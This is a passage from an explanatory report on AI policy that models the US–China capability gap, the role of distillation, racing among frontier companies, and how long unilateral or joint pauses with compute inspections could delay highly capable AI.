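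The gap appears much smaller in other reports. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper.

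A small percentage gap in scores can still mean a long delay. Qwen3-Max's ECI score was less than 6% below Gemini 3 Pro's, but developers had needed more than half a year to make that much progress. The percentages also come from different tests, so they don't show a steady trend from March to October.

Estimates in months also depend on the method, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match the trailing model to the next leading model above or below it, or compare two fitted trend lines. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight ECI points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months of progress.

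CAISI compared models that were already public. American researchers may have had better unreleased models for months, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, so the US lead in AI research could be longer than these tests show. Chinese companies may also hold models back. A US rule that delayed only public release would shrink the measured lead, even if American research did not slow down.

### How much of China's progress is copying?

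Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because developers can keep reusing the answer to one expensive question.

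A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and neither gave a figure for how much distillation contributed.

A reliable figure for distillation wouldn't be enough to check Gan's 81%, because diffusion also includes published methods and stolen secrets. If the better algorithms came from American papers, diffusion's share could be high even if distillation was a minor factor. If Chinese researchers discovered most of them, the share would be lower, and China would catch up sooner if the United States halted. The documents show that copying is common, but not how much progress would remain without it.

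There is some support for the idea that the gains from copying run out. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could become dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

The answer affects which policies would protect an American lead during a pause. In Gan's main case, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens China's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3. Better security would therefore help more than restricting chips, but this depends on the unmeasured 81%. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown that gave companies time to improve security could increase the American lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. With current security, China might get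 those models soon after American companies built them.

### Races among companies in one country

A company that slows down alone has less effect on the frontier, because its closest rivals may be only a few months behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally advanced companies competing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three, but each company counts only the risk to itself. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning the prize, so each company races.

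| Research share of the company that slows | That company's final lag | Rivals' research share | Final lag of the country's best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 months | 46% | About 2 weeks |
| 5% | 15.1 months | 44% | About 3 weeks |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 35% | About 2 months |

The lags in this table come from putting Gan's research shares into the formula for compute floors. The rivals normally spend 50% of their compute on capability research and slow down a little when one competitor does. Even if that competitor almost stops, the country's best system arrives only two months late.

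If the same 0.06% limit applied to all three companies, the takeoff would take 69 months instead of 18. Gan finds this limit best for the companies as a group, given a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan set the strength of competition to make racing companies spend half their compute on research, so the model doesn't independently explain the 18 months. The model also leaves out copying between companies, so if the company that slowed had been the main source of new methods, its rivals would slow down more than the table shows.

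Six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. It therefore doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, although the audits could still make development safer.

### What changes if both countries slow down

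If the United States paused alone, it would probably have to resume when China caught up. The AI Futures Project expects the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead, so it thinks domestic rules can gain at most about a year. In the scenario, delaying top-expert-dominating AI by a year would take a 23-month pause, almost twice as long as the United States could pause without losing its lead.

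If both countries stopped capability research, the gap between them would stay fixed, and neither would have to resume to keep the other from catching up. A 24-month joint pause would delay top-expert-dominating AI by 12.5 months, and a 36-month pause would delay it by 21.6 months. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years and potentially decades of extra time.

The United States could also slow down for longer without an agreement if it didn't stop completely. In Gan's main case, American developers stay ahead as long as they spend at least about 0.85% of their compute on capability research. If they spent 5%, they would finish about 15 months late and still lead throughout. But when their lead was smallest, China would need only 4.5 months to catch up if American developers then halted, so they would have much less room for another pause.

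Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks domestic rules would make a deal with China more likely. He told Lawfare that supporters of a tougher line on China are wrong to insist on a deal before domestic rules. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he also argued that slowing American progress slows China, because China builds on so much of it. This argument is much weaker if the people close to Chinese developers are right about distillation.

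### Less time to answer a secret advance

A joint pause becomes easier to break as compute grows, even though the capability gap stays the same. For a follower that starts six months behind, copies nothing and has as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time after d months of joint pause is:

months to catch up = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 / 2^(d/12))

The term 0.293 is the research needed to close the six-month gap, as a fraction of the research the leader would do at full speed in the first 12 months after Automated Coder. The follower can do research faster as the pause goes on.

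| Months of joint pause before the secret advance | Main case | Follower with the leader's compute | Same follower, using only 1% of its compute in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 |

Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a violation. In the main case, they would catch one in time at the start of the pause, but after a year the follower would overtake the leader before they noticed. An agreement would therefore need faster detection each year.

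The last column shows how much good inspections could help. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. If inspectors could prevent secret research in all of them, a cheating country could use only about a hundredth of its compute and would work a tenth as fast. The time it needed to catch up would still shrink as the pause went on, but even after two years it would be more than nine months.

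Gan asks how long both countries would pay for enough inspections to deter cheating. In the example, they would do so for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that no agreement works even at the start. Gan had no evidence for how much each country would value winning or avoiding catastrophe, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than forecast how long a treaty would last.

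A country that overtakes a paused rival can also lose its lead later. If China broke a 36-month pause on its first day and the United States didn't respond until the end, China would be at 0.21 by then, but the United States would still reach top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6. A secret advance would help China mainly if it could use its temporary lead, for example in a military or cyber conflict.

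Kokotajlo also proposes a way to reduce the reward for breaking the agreement. If it collapsed, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed, so the race would resume with roughly the compute that existed before the deal, instead of 10 or 100 times as much. But each country would have to believe that the other would really destroy the data centres.
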